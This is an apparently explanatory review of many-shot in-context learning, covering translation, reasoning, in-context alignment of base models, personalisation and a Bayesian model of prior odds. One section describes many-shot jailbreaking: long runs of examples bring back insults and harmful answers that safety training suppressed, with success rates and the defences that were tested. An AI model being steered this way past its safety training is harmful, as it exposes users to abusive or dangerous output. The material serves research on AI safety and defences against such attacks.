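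Some of the gain may also come from learning the conventions of FLORES+, which supplied both the examples and the test sentences. When Lu and colleagues used Bible verses as examples instead, Gemini reached only 25.3 in Oro with 1,000 of them, and its Quechua score ended slightly below its starting point. In Efik, however, Bible verses worked almost as well as Wikipedia text. The verses differ from the test sentences in vocabulary as well as style, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from learning those conventions.

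### Reasoning as a second test

Gains on reasoning tasks can also stop after a few examples, even though these tasks usually have one right answer and are easier to score than translations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's 55-point jump on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, came from only four examples. Four examples cannot teach that much science, so they probably showed the model how to give its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Upasani and colleagues measured 87.6% accuracy without examples, 94.7% with 4, and 94.8% with both 16 and 32. On GPQA, accuracy peaked with 4 examples, after a gain of only 4 points.

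Upasani and colleagues then gave the model worked solutions to GPQA questions, written by another model, and accuracy again peaked with 4 solutions. They suggest that long solutions compete for the model's attention. The solutions came from the same set of 198 questions they used for testing, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Many-shot chain-of-thought prompting puts many worked solutions in the prompt. In tests by Chung and colleagues, it mainly helped models trained to reason, and part of their advantage comes from the reasoning step itself. With 128 worked solutions, Qwen3-14B solved 73.1% of geometry problems with its reasoning mode on and 65.8% with it off.

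A model cannot simply copy a worked solution from a similar example, as it can a label. To test whether models were learning the methods, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first example. This did no harm with 16 examples, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. They conclude that the models absorb procedures from the examples. The result supports only a modest effect, because Qwen3-8B's accuracy had risen from 57.6% with 16 examples to 67.0% with 128, and it kept most of that gain even with the wrong solutions.

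Models also did better with solutions they had written themselves than with those supplied with the dataset, even when some of the self-written solutions had wrong final answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that a model must be able to follow a solution to use it.

The order of the examples also matters more for worked solutions than for classification. When Chung and colleagues shuffled the same examples five times, the spread in accuracy grew with the number of examples on reasoning tasks but stayed low on classification. They then compared an order in which each example led gradually to the next with one that grouped related problems but changed direction abruptly. The gradual order gave higher accuracy in all 16 comparisons on number theory and geometry, although some differences were under a point.

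*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) shows mathematically, for a much simpler model, that longer reasoning can remove the remaining error only if the prompt has enough examples and the training tasks were varied enough.

Even a strong reasoning model does not improve on every task when given more examples. GPT-5.2, the only closed model that Chung and colleagues tested, solved 76.0% of geometry problems with 16 worked solutions in the prompt and 75.8% with 128. On questions about detective stories, its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.7% over the same range.

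## Why do behaviors suppressed by safety training return as examples accumulate?

Safety training makes chat models very unlikely to produce certain behaviors, such as insulting the user or helping with dangerous requests. But the model usually learned how to produce these behaviors from its original training text, and examples in the prompt can bring them back. The effect keeps growing well past about four examples, where gains on German translation and school mathematics had mostly stopped.

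Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's summary of the study by Anil and colleagues, describes tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) with up to 256 examples. In Claude 2.0, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the unwanted answers fell along a power law as the number of examples grew, and a selection of harmless tasks followed the same kind of law. Ordinary in-context learning produces the same curve, so the return of suppressed behaviors needs no special explanation. Larger models often needed fewer examples, perhaps because they learn better from a prompt.

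Training the model to refuse such prompts only delayed the effect. According to Schaeffer, a co-author of the study, it raised the number of examples needed but kept the same scaling law. In the power-law formula, the starting point C rises while the exponent α stays the same. If training doubled the curve's height above K and α stayed at 0.5, it would take four times as many examples to reach the same NLL as before.

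*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the power law again in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labeled 100 answers per setting as appropriate or inappropriate, and the table gives the share labeled inappropriate. The last column shows the same model after extra training against many-shot jailbreaking.

| Behavior | 0 examples | 4 examples | Most examples tested (28 or 48) | Most examples, after extra training |
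|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 2% | 42% | 96% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5% | 4% | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6% | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1% | 3% | 21% | 4% |

With four examples, the results on harmful requests are nearly the same as with none, although the fitted NLL curves fall from the start. Anthropic's count of harmful answers from Claude 2.0 likewise began to rise only beyond a certain number of examples. A pass-or-fail measure does not show the early increase in the likelihood of a harmful answer.

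### What training changes

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see how tuning had affected unwanted behaviors. They filled the context window with examples of these behaviors, drawn from a set of harmful requests and three yes-or-no personality tests, and recorded the probability of the target answer after each example. They then fitted a formula with separate parameters for how probable a behavior is before any examples and how well the model predicts the behavior's outputs after recognizing the behavior.

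Instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of the unwanted behaviors, but with enough examples, the fitted probability of these behaviors approached its maximum in the model both with and without tuning. Arora and colleagues conclude that the tuning left the model able to learn the behaviors from examples.

This conclusion rests on one pair of models and on a formula that fits about as well as others without those parameters, but a controlled experiment gives it some independent support. Arora and colleagues trained small models on text from five artificial sources and then tuned them to favor one source. A little tuning strongly changed the starting probabilities but left the models' knowledge of the other sources intact. More tuning began to reduce that knowledge, though larger models needed more tuning before this happened. The researchers suggest that real instruction tuning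 may leave knowledge intact because it uses so much less computation than the original training.

Ackerman and Panickssery's results show that training can do more than delay the effect. They fine-tuned their model on about 4,000 prompts, including ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended in a proper response. After this training, the NLL of unwanted answers stopped falling as examples accumulated on three of the four datasets. The model could learn a harmless task from examples as well as before, so the training had not simply weakened in-context learning. In long harmless conversations, however, judges preferred the original model's answers.

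They attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the range of prompt formats in their training data. Without that range, the protection did not carry over to new datasets. But they tested only 8,192 tokens of context, and on the first set of harmful requests the NLL still fell slowly. From that slope they estimate that failures would begin around 256 examples, so on this dataset the training may only have delayed the effect.

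### The yes-or-no persona tests

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) traced the rise in finer detail. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five traits that its training makes unlikely: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement is something the model would say. The answer that fits the trait was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest, so always answering "yes" would match the trait only 50% of the time.

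Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of the matching answer with 0 to 128 examples, using 100 random sequences for each number of examples. The probability changed slowly at first, rose sharply around 50%, and leveled off within 128 examples. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar curves. The researchers had picked traits that they expected to approach 100% within that range, so the curves level off mostly because probability cannot exceed 100%, and the figure of 128 examples can't be generalized to other behaviors.

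They also changed the model's starting tendency, without changing the examples, through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state to push it toward or away from a trait. Steering toward the trait shifted the whole curve toward fewer examples, and steering away shifted it toward more. A formula fitted to their data predicted how many examples would make the trait more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed numbers.

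This is stronger evidence for the role of the starting point than a comparison of two existing models, which differ in many ways. But very strong steering drove the answers toward chance, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

In two further tests by Bigelow and colleagues, the behaviors rose over fewer examples. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples. Traits that were more probable from the start, such as an interest in science, sometimes rose more sharply or leveled off earlier. The formula predicted these traits less well, with a correlation of 0.87 versus 0.98 for the original five.

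### A harmless parallel

Bigelow and colleagues tested examples that contradict the ordinary meaning of words. They gave the model sentences from financial news labeled "positive", "neutral" or "negative", but permuted the labels' meanings. The probability of the permuted label followed a similar curve, but the model needed substantially more examples than for the personas. The examples have to overcome the model's strong prior about what "positive" means, which is unlikely to come from safety training.

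*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) shows the early part of such an increase. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled about 90% of film reviews correctly. One example with a swapped label lowered its accuracy by only 5 to 10 percentage points. With eight, it gave the swapped label 52% of the time on one dataset and 53% on another.

Krishna Kumar concludes that prompting cannot make small models override the meaning of a label. Eight examples are too few to support that conclusion, because the same model adopted permuted labels when Bigelow and colleagues gave it more examples. The film reviews had two labels and the financial news had three, so the two curves are not exactly comparable.

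The earlier paper *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise reports that models learned flipped labels more slowly than arbitrary ones, and arbitrary ones more slowly than the usual ones. It also found that predictions on flipped labels did not keep improving as contrary examples accumulated, so a low starting point can slow learning, and the model may never catch up.

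### Newer models and defenses

The effect is weaker in newer models but has not disappeared. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave unwanted answers with 32 to 256 examples. The rate rose with the number of examples and reached 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Adding a single fixed example of a refusal to the input kept the rates below about 2.5% over the whole range.

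One refusal could therefore outweigh hundreds of contrary examples. Chen and colleagues suggest this happens because safety training maps many kinds of harmful request to one narrow set of refusals, so a single reminder has a strong effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal helped much less at the start of the prompt than at the end. The number of examples on each side is thus a poor predictor of how the model will respond.

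Chen and colleagues also looked at how two small open models represent a harmful request internally. As the number of examples grew from 1 to 16, the representation of the same request moved gradually from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. They interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, in which each example has an effect similar to a small weight update. Their derivation is an approximation that holds only for small changes, and a gradual shift is also consistent with other explanations. Still, the measurement shows that the change inside the models begins well before 256 examples.

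Developers also screen prompts before they reach the model. In one case reported by the 2024 study, screening lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. In its system card for the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that it updates its multi-turn safety tests as attacks change, and that the model's results are comparable to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. These overall results do not show how the model's behavior changes as examples accumulate. The newest models with a published many-shot curve appear to be those Chen and colleagues tested, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in the leading models of late 2026.

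### What makes the climb long and visible

A behavior with a starting probability of 0.1% can become almost a thousand times more likely, while one that already appears half the time can at most double. Insults and harmful answers start low because of safety training, and permuted labels start low because they conflict with the ordinary meaning of the words. The steering experiment and the results for more likely traits both suggest that behaviors with a higher starting probability have less far to rise.

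But the model also has to be able to perform the behavior. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can already write an insult or tell good financial news from bad, so the examples only have to show that the prompt calls for it. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) provides a contrasting case, in which Gemma 2 27B had to read a string of 20 ones and zeros and track whether the count of ones so far was odd or even. Accuracy barely reached 2% with 300 examples in the prompt, while fine-tuning the weights on about 100 examples raised it to 100%. The model could learn the task, but not from prompts of up to 300 examples alone.

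The scoring makes the increase easy to see. The persona tests measure the probability of one of two words. Ackerman and Panickssery told their judge to decide only whether an answer was appropriate and to ignore whether it was thorough or clever. A clumsy insult therefore counted as much as an elaborate one, and the score could rise from almost 0 to almost 100% without the writing getting any better.

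These features do not determine how many examples a behavior needs to emerge. When Gemini translated into Tamazight, it was also unlikely at first to use the Tifinagh script, which it could already write, yet one example was enough. A whole sentence in Tifinagh leaves little doubt about which script to use, whereas many kinds of people could answer "yes" to a statement about getting ahead in life. Two findings fit this explanation. In the artificial-text experiments by Arora and colleagues, models generally learned faster from longer examples. In the persona tests, narcissism took more examples to emerge than the other traits, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its examples may carry a weaker signal.

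## What happens when examples are used to teach open-ended helpfulness?

A base model may be able to answer a question well and still continue the prompt with something else. Examples of requests with good answers can show the model that the prompt calls for a good answer, much as examples of insults lead a model to produce insults. Researchers first tried this with about ten examples, then with three, and later with up to 250.

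### From retrieved examples to three fixed ones

Han's *In-Context Alignment* (2023) gave the base version of Llama-2-13B an average of 9.4 examples for each request. A search model picked the most similar ones from 9,716 user prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered. The test had 300 requests for help with tasks such as creative writing and brainstorming, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them. Meta's chat version of Llama-2-13B won 84.1%.

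When Han replaced the retrieved examples with an average of 10.8 random ones, the base model still won 62.9% of comparisons. About three quarters of the gain therefore came without matching the examples to the request, which means that much of what the model needed was the same for every request. Han did not vary the number of examples separately. The original Llama model won only 36.7% with an average of 3.2 retrieved examples, but it was also a weaker model.

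In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used the same three examples for every request. Their prompt, URIAL (short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), is 1,011 tokens long, including a set of rules about being helpful, honest and harmless. They rewrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list of detailed points and a short summary. One example answers a question about renewable energy. In another, a user wants to torture a friend for stealing money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better options.

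Lin and colleagues put together 1,000 requests to test the prompt. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, including helpfulness, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 harmful ones on safety. The rows with no examples also lack URIAL's rules.

| Base model | Examples | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
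| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8 | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 4.52 | 5.00 | 4.62 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0 | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1 | 4.60 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3 | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |

Llama-2-70B got most of its gain from the first example. Going from three examples to eight raised Llama-2-7B's average score, but only because its safety score improved while the other five fell. One of the five added examples was about safety. Lin and colleagues therefore recommended three examples. However, Mistral-7B already scored close to the maximum of 5 with three, so the scale left little room for further improvement.

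Lin and colleagues also tested retrieved examples, with which Llama-2-7B scored 3.98 for helpfulness, compared with 4.22 with URIAL. In this test, the style of a few fixed answers mattered more than how closely the examples matched the request. With URIAL, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B had higher averages than their official instruction-tuned versions, which scored 4.44 and 4.67.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, tested which part of the URIAL prompt produces the gain. They removed the rules, the examples and the formatting marks in every combination, using the Llama-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Every prompt with examples scored higher than every prompt without them, regardless of model size. The lowest average for the 7-billion-parameter model with examples was 4.19, and the highest for the 70-billion-parameter model without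 them was 3.81. When the prompt included examples, the rules and formatting made little difference.

### The curve up to 250 examples

Zhao and colleagues tried many more examples on two small base models, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral's context window holds about 50 of their examples, and they gave Llama up to 250. The examples came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Each request combines two randomly chosen skills, such as analyzing performance metrics and writing review articles.

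For each number of examples, they averaged the results over five random selections from SkillMix. They kept URIAL's rules in every prompt. One version of the experiment also included URIAL's three examples, while the other used only examples from SkillMix. Both versions scaled similarly.

For both models, the MT-Bench score for the first answer in each conversation rose with 3, 10 and 20 examples. Beyond 30 examples, the scores did not clearly improve, and Llama's declined slightly past 100. The score for the second answer did not improve. Lower-quality examples from another dataset gave lower scores. Fine-tuning on more of the SkillMix data kept raising scores.

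Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has ten times as many requests as MT-Bench. They used its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. A model as good as GPT-4 Turbo would score 50%. The table gives the average of three runs ± their standard deviation.

| Examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
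| 0 | 2.92% ± 0.0 | 2.99% ± 0.0 |
| 1 | 11.98% ± 0.7 | 8.66% ± 2.7 |
| 3 | 12.50% ± 1.3 | 11.56% ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 14.86% ± 0.4 | 15.11% ± 1.9 |
| 20 | 13.20% ± 0.7 | 15.18% ± 0.8 |
| 30 | 12.45% ± 0.1 | 13.90% ± 0.2 |
| 40 | 12.51% ± 1.3 | 14.95% ± 0.7 |
| 50 | 13.80% ± 0.7 | 15.49% ± 0.8 |

The first 10 examples gave Llama 97% of its total gain. Mistral's score peaked at 14.86% with 10 examples, and the first example alone produced three quarters of its improvement up to that point. The score fell by 2.4 points between 10 and 30 examples, a large drop compared with the variation between runs, but partly recovered by 50.

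Llama's win rate did not rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples. It rose by 6.5 points between 1 and 10 examples. At the same rate per tenfold increase, it would have reached 19.6% with 50 examples, but it reached only 15.5%. However, the variation between runs is large enough to hide a further gain of about a point.

The AlpacaEval series ends at 50 examples, so the evidence for a plateau between 50 and 250 comes only from Llama's MT-Bench scores. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, which makes small changes hard to detect. Averaging over five selections of examples reduces the noise from the choice of examples, but not the uncertainty from testing on so few conversations.

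Prompt length is unlikely to explain why the gains stop. If 250 examples fit in Llama's 128,000-token window, each averages about 500 tokens, and 30 take up about 15,000. The instruction-tuned version of the same model kept improving on classification up to 64,000 tokens. Prompt length could still contribute to the slight decline past 100 examples, or about 50,000 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can infer the style of the answers from the prompt, but that the learning signal is too weak for the model to benefit from many examples. The curves are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

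### Choosing better examples

A few well-chosen examples can do as well as many random ones. Zhao and colleagues started with URIAL's three examples and tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth. They kept the one that gave the highest first-answer score on MT-Bench, using GPT-4 Turbo as a cheaper judge. They then chose a fifth and a sixth the same way from a smaller pool. The table shows the final scores, with GPT-4 judging MT-Bench.

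| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B-v0.2, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B-v0.2, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's 3 examples | 6.95 | 7.28% | 7.00 | 8.22% |
| 1 more | 7.61 | 8.61% | 7.52 | 7.53% |
| 2 more | 7.77 | 8.16% | 7.47 | 7.78% |
| 3 more | 7.81 | 8.19% | 7.43 | 8.55% |

On MT-Bench, the fourth example was enough to match the best score that either model had reached with any number of random examples. It raised Llama's score by 0.66 points, and most of the 100 candidates improved the score as a fourth example. The fifth and sixth examples together added only 0.20, even though the search could choose the best candidate each time. The official instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scores 8.27, so the first added example closed half the gap between URIAL and that model, and all three closed about two thirds.

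Zhao and colleagues chose examples by their results on the same 80 conversations used for the final scores, which probably inflates the gains. On AlpacaEval, which was not used to choose examples, Llama improved by about one point and Mistral improved only with all three additions.

Three random SkillMix examples, used without any of URIAL's, scored 11.56% on AlpacaEval with Llama and 12.50% with Mistral, much higher than any of the searched prompts. The searched prompts all kept URIAL's examples, which may have lowered their scores. A prompt can therefore be nearly the best on one test of helpfulness and well below the best on another.

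The best examples also differ between models. Zhao and colleagues ran a second search with Mistral-7B-v0.2 on a different dataset, then gave the chosen examples to Mixtral-8x22B, a much larger base model. Mixtral's MT-Bench score was 8.28 with URIAL alone and 8.36, 7.79 and 8.58 with one, two and three added examples. An older Llama-2 model went from 5.19 to 5.57 with two added examples and dropped to 5.10 with three.

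Rewriting the example answers can help without adding more examples. *RIDE* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers in several styles, then searched for the best set of three examples. Compared with URIAL, the best set for MT-Bench raised the overall score by 0.23 points for Llama-2-7B, 0.28 for Mistral-7B and 0.32 for OLMo-7B. But with so few examples, each one has a large effect on the model's behavior. The same set gave much lower safety scores than URIAL on a different test because none of its three examples showed how to respond to a harmful request.

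### Models that already follow instructions

Examples of general helpfulness can make an instruction-tuned model slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues gave the URIAL prompt to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and its first-answer score on MT-Bench fell from 7.92 to 7.58. The standard deviation over three runs was below 0.1 in both cases. With the prompt's rules alone, the model scored 7.80, so about two thirds of the drop came when the examples were added.

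The score was 7.54 with one example and 7.70 with two, so it did not fall steadily as examples were added. When Zhao and colleagues added more SkillMix examples, the score again declined slightly and never exceeded the score without examples.

Most users face this case because they usually work with instruction-tuned models. A likely reason for the drop is that training had already taught the model a way of answering that suited the test, and the examples pulled it toward a different one. Zhao and colleagues tested only one instruction-tuned model, so the drop may be larger or smaller in others.

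### Larger and newer models

Larger base models give better answers with URIAL, but most still fall short of their instruction-tuned versions. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on MT-Bench, and the table shows some of the first-answer scores.

| Model | Base version with URIAL | Official instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 |
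| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 |

Only Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B did better with URIAL than with instruction tuning, and these are the two models for which Lin and colleagues had reported that result. Their conclusion that three examples can match instruction tuning did not hold for the other models Zhao and colleagues tested, partly because instruction tuning had improved. From Mistral-7B-v0.1 to v0.2, the base model's score with URIAL fell, while the official tuned version's score rose by 0.75 points.

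Later work on helpfulness has mostly kept to short prompts and small models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, used three to six examples with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. They compared a model's next-token probabilities with and without examples. The examples strongly affected the first tokens of an answer and had little effect on later ones.

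Liu and colleagues then had the models write the first ten tokens of each answer with the examples in the prompt and the rest without them. To make up for the missing examples, they copied part of the model's internal state from the first stage into the second. These answers scored higher than those from ordinary prompting. If examples mainly help a model start its answer the right way, a few may be enough, but Liu and colleagues did not test long prompts.

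*P-Aligner* (2025) compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a stronger opponent, GPT-4o, on four sets of requests. The base model won at most 2% of comparisons without URIAL and between 5% and 23% with it. URIAL's three examples again improved the results greatly but left the model far behind its opponent.

There are many-shot results for larger models on other tasks that require written output. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* reports that Qwen2.5-72B improved significantly between 128 and 1,024 examples on Break and SMCalFlow, two tasks it describes as open-ended. In Break, the model splits a complex question into simple steps, and in SMCalFlow it turns a spoken-style request into a short program. Each input has a reference output in a fixed notation that the model has to learn. These gains are consistent with the translation results,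 but they are not evidence about general helpfulness.

The finding that helpfulness levels off after 10 to 30 examples has been tested only narrowly. The full curves of helpfulness against number of examples appear to come from one study of two base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, plus a shorter test of one instruction-tuned model. For larger models, the published results on helpfulness mostly cover one to six examples. These results are consistent with an early plateau, but they cannot show how a leading model of late 2026 would perform with hundreds of examples.

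### Personal style and preferences

Without examples, a model has no information about an unfamiliar person's writing style or tastes. If gains in general helpfulness stop early only because the model has already learned what a helpful answer looks like, adding examples of personal style should keep improving its responses for longer.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this with emails, blog posts, forum posts and news articles by 400 people. They gave a model several texts by one author and a summary of another text by the same author, and asked it to write the summarized text in that author's style. To measure success, they trained classifiers to recognize each author and counted how often the right author was among a classifier's top five guesses.

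Five examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 28.9% to 59.6% on emails and from 19.6% to 44.3% on blog posts. But results hardly changed when Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples between 2 and 10, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Blog post scores had plenty of room to improve, because the classifiers recognized the writers' real posts 95.5% of the time. The measure also did not depend on a language model's judgment of the writing.

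The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When Wang and colleagues chose five texts on the same topic as the target, the average success rate on emails across the three models fell from 69.3% to 36.0%. They suggest that texts on one topic show too little of an author's range. Han found that similar examples helped with general requests, so similarity to the request seems less useful for learning a style.

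Other tests of personal writing also show early peaks, though they use few examples:

- For *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best imitations with five. They suggest that further excerpts may add no useful information about the style, or may make the prompt too long for the model to use well.
- In *PLUME* (2026), scientific abstracts improved slightly as the number of examples from the same user rose from one to three or four, then leveled off. Titles were best with one or two.

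Experiments on predicting and following preferences give similar results. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of two answers a particular user will prefer. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier choice by that user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The single step from three to four is too little to establish a plateau. In *APM* (2026), a benchmark for adapting answers to a user's preferred style, prompts with retrieved examples did no better when there were more users to retrieve from. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck was the model's ability to extract the style from the examples.

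Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, used longer prompts. They simulated eight users who differed in whether they wanted simple or expert explanations, short or detailed ones, and a friendly or impersonal tone. For each of 50 questions, GPT-4o picked which of four answers a given user would prefer. Thonet and colleagues put all 50 choices into the prompt of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and had it answer new questions for that user. A judge then rated the answers on a five-point scale for how well they suited the user.

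The 50 choices raised the score by 0.30 points over a prompt with none. Retrieving only the choices on similar questions gave the same gain. Asking the model to describe the user before answering increased the gain slightly, to 0.33. Fine-tuning the model on the same 50 choices gave a gain of 0.54, so the choices contained useful information that the model did not pick up from the prompt.

Thonet and colleagues got a less clear result from a second test, in which the model decided what each of ten fantasy characters would do, given 64 of that character's earlier decisions in the prompt. Using all 64 decisions gave a gain of 0.24 points, compared with 0.17 for retrieved decisions. When the model first described the character, the gain was 0.32, the same as from fine-tuning. A larger set of examples can therefore help somewhat with preferences, and part of the difficulty may be getting a small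 model to work out what the examples have in common.

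## Is the model already helpful before the examples arrive?

Base models learn from text that includes many good answers to questions, in textbooks, help forums and advice columns, so a helpful answer may be fairly likely even before any examples. If so, a few examples are enough to make the model answer helpfully, and later ones change little. Behaviors that safety training has suppressed start out far less likely, so their likelihood has more room to increase. Under this explanation, the model learns from examples in the same way in both cases, and the curves differ because the behaviors start at different likelihoods.

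### Task recognition and task learning

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways examples can help a model, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the kinds of input and output in the prompt to identify a task it already knows, then applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from inputs to outputs. Task recognition does not depend on which output goes with which input, so scrambling the pairs should prevent task learning but not task recognition.

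Pan and colleagues used this difference to measure the two separately. They tested three families of base models from 2020 to 2023 (GPT-3, OPT and LLaMA) on 16 classification datasets with up to 32 examples, and changed only the labels and the wording around them:

| Labels in the examples | What the model can use | Effect of adding examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning | Highest accuracy overall |
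| Drawn at random from the real labels | Recognition only | Accuracy stays roughly flat |
| Correct, but replaced by numbers, letters or symbols | Learning only | Accuracy rises in large models |

With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points after 8 examples, and neither more examples nor a larger model helped much. With numbers as labels, small models barely improved with more examples, while the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 to match their accuracy with the ordinary labels. The models couldn't infer a class from its number alone, because the researchers reassigned the numbers for every prompt.

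These results suggest why two kinds of task could have such different curves. Classification with many similar labels depends largely on task learning, so each new example can help. If general helpfulness mostly requires recognition, extra examples should stop helping early. But the boundary between task learning and recognition is not sharp. Pan and colleagues point out that a model might handle a new mapping by relating it to concepts from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

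Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that different attention heads handle task recognition and task learning. Working mainly with Llama-3-8B and eight-example prompts, they identified recognition heads, which push the model toward the set of possible labels, and learning heads, which push it toward the right label within that set. Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top learning heads made the model choose wrong labels much more often, but most of its answers were still valid labels.

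One experiment by Yang and colleagues fits poorly with the starting-point explanation. They asked the model for short positive or negative film reviews, without examples, and added the output of either the recognition heads or the learning heads to its internal state. The learning heads improved the reviews far more. The researchers conclude that free-form writing depends less on recognizing a set of labels and more on applying the right mapping. However, they define recognition by a set of label words, which a film review does not have. Their recognition heads may therefore not capture a base model's recognition that an answer should follow a request for help.

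Zhao and colleagues ran a closer equivalent of the scrambled-label test for helpfulness. They altered URIAL's three examples and recorded the MT-Bench score for the first answer in each conversation:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Requests without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without requests | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers paired with the wrong requests | 5.04 | 5.69 |
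| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

In both models, examples containing only answers gave more than 80% of the gain from complete examples. A model can therefore get most of the benefit without seeing how requests lead to answers, which is consistent with task recognition. But when requests were paired with the wrong answers, the models did worse than with no examples, whereas random labels had done little damage in classification. With six wrong pairs, Llama's score fell to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. So the models do quickly pick up the relation between request and answer. Correct pairs may only show a relation the model would have assumed anyway.

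### How the starting odds set the number of examples

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the starting-point explanation a mathematical form. Suppose a model can show a target behavior, c, or anything else, c′. The odds of c are its probability divided by the probability of c′. Each set of examples multiplies those odds by a ratio: how probable the examples are if c is the right behavior, divided by how probable they are if it is not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

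log odds after the examples = log prior odds + log [p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)]

The first term, b, is the starting point. It is zero if the behavior is as likely as not, and negative if it is unlikely. The second term is the evidence. If every example were equally informative, an ideal learner would gain the same amount from each, and the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Language models gain less from each further example. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume, in line with the power law, that the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Summed over N examples, these contributions come to roughly γN^(1−α), where γ reflects how strong the evidence is. The full model is then:

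log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

The behavior becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. For a negative b, that happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the illustrative values γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are b + √N. The table shows the resulting probability for three starting points.

| Examples | b = −8 | b = −3 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 4.7% | 50% |
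| 4 | 0.2% | 26.9% | 88% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 73.1% | 98.2% |
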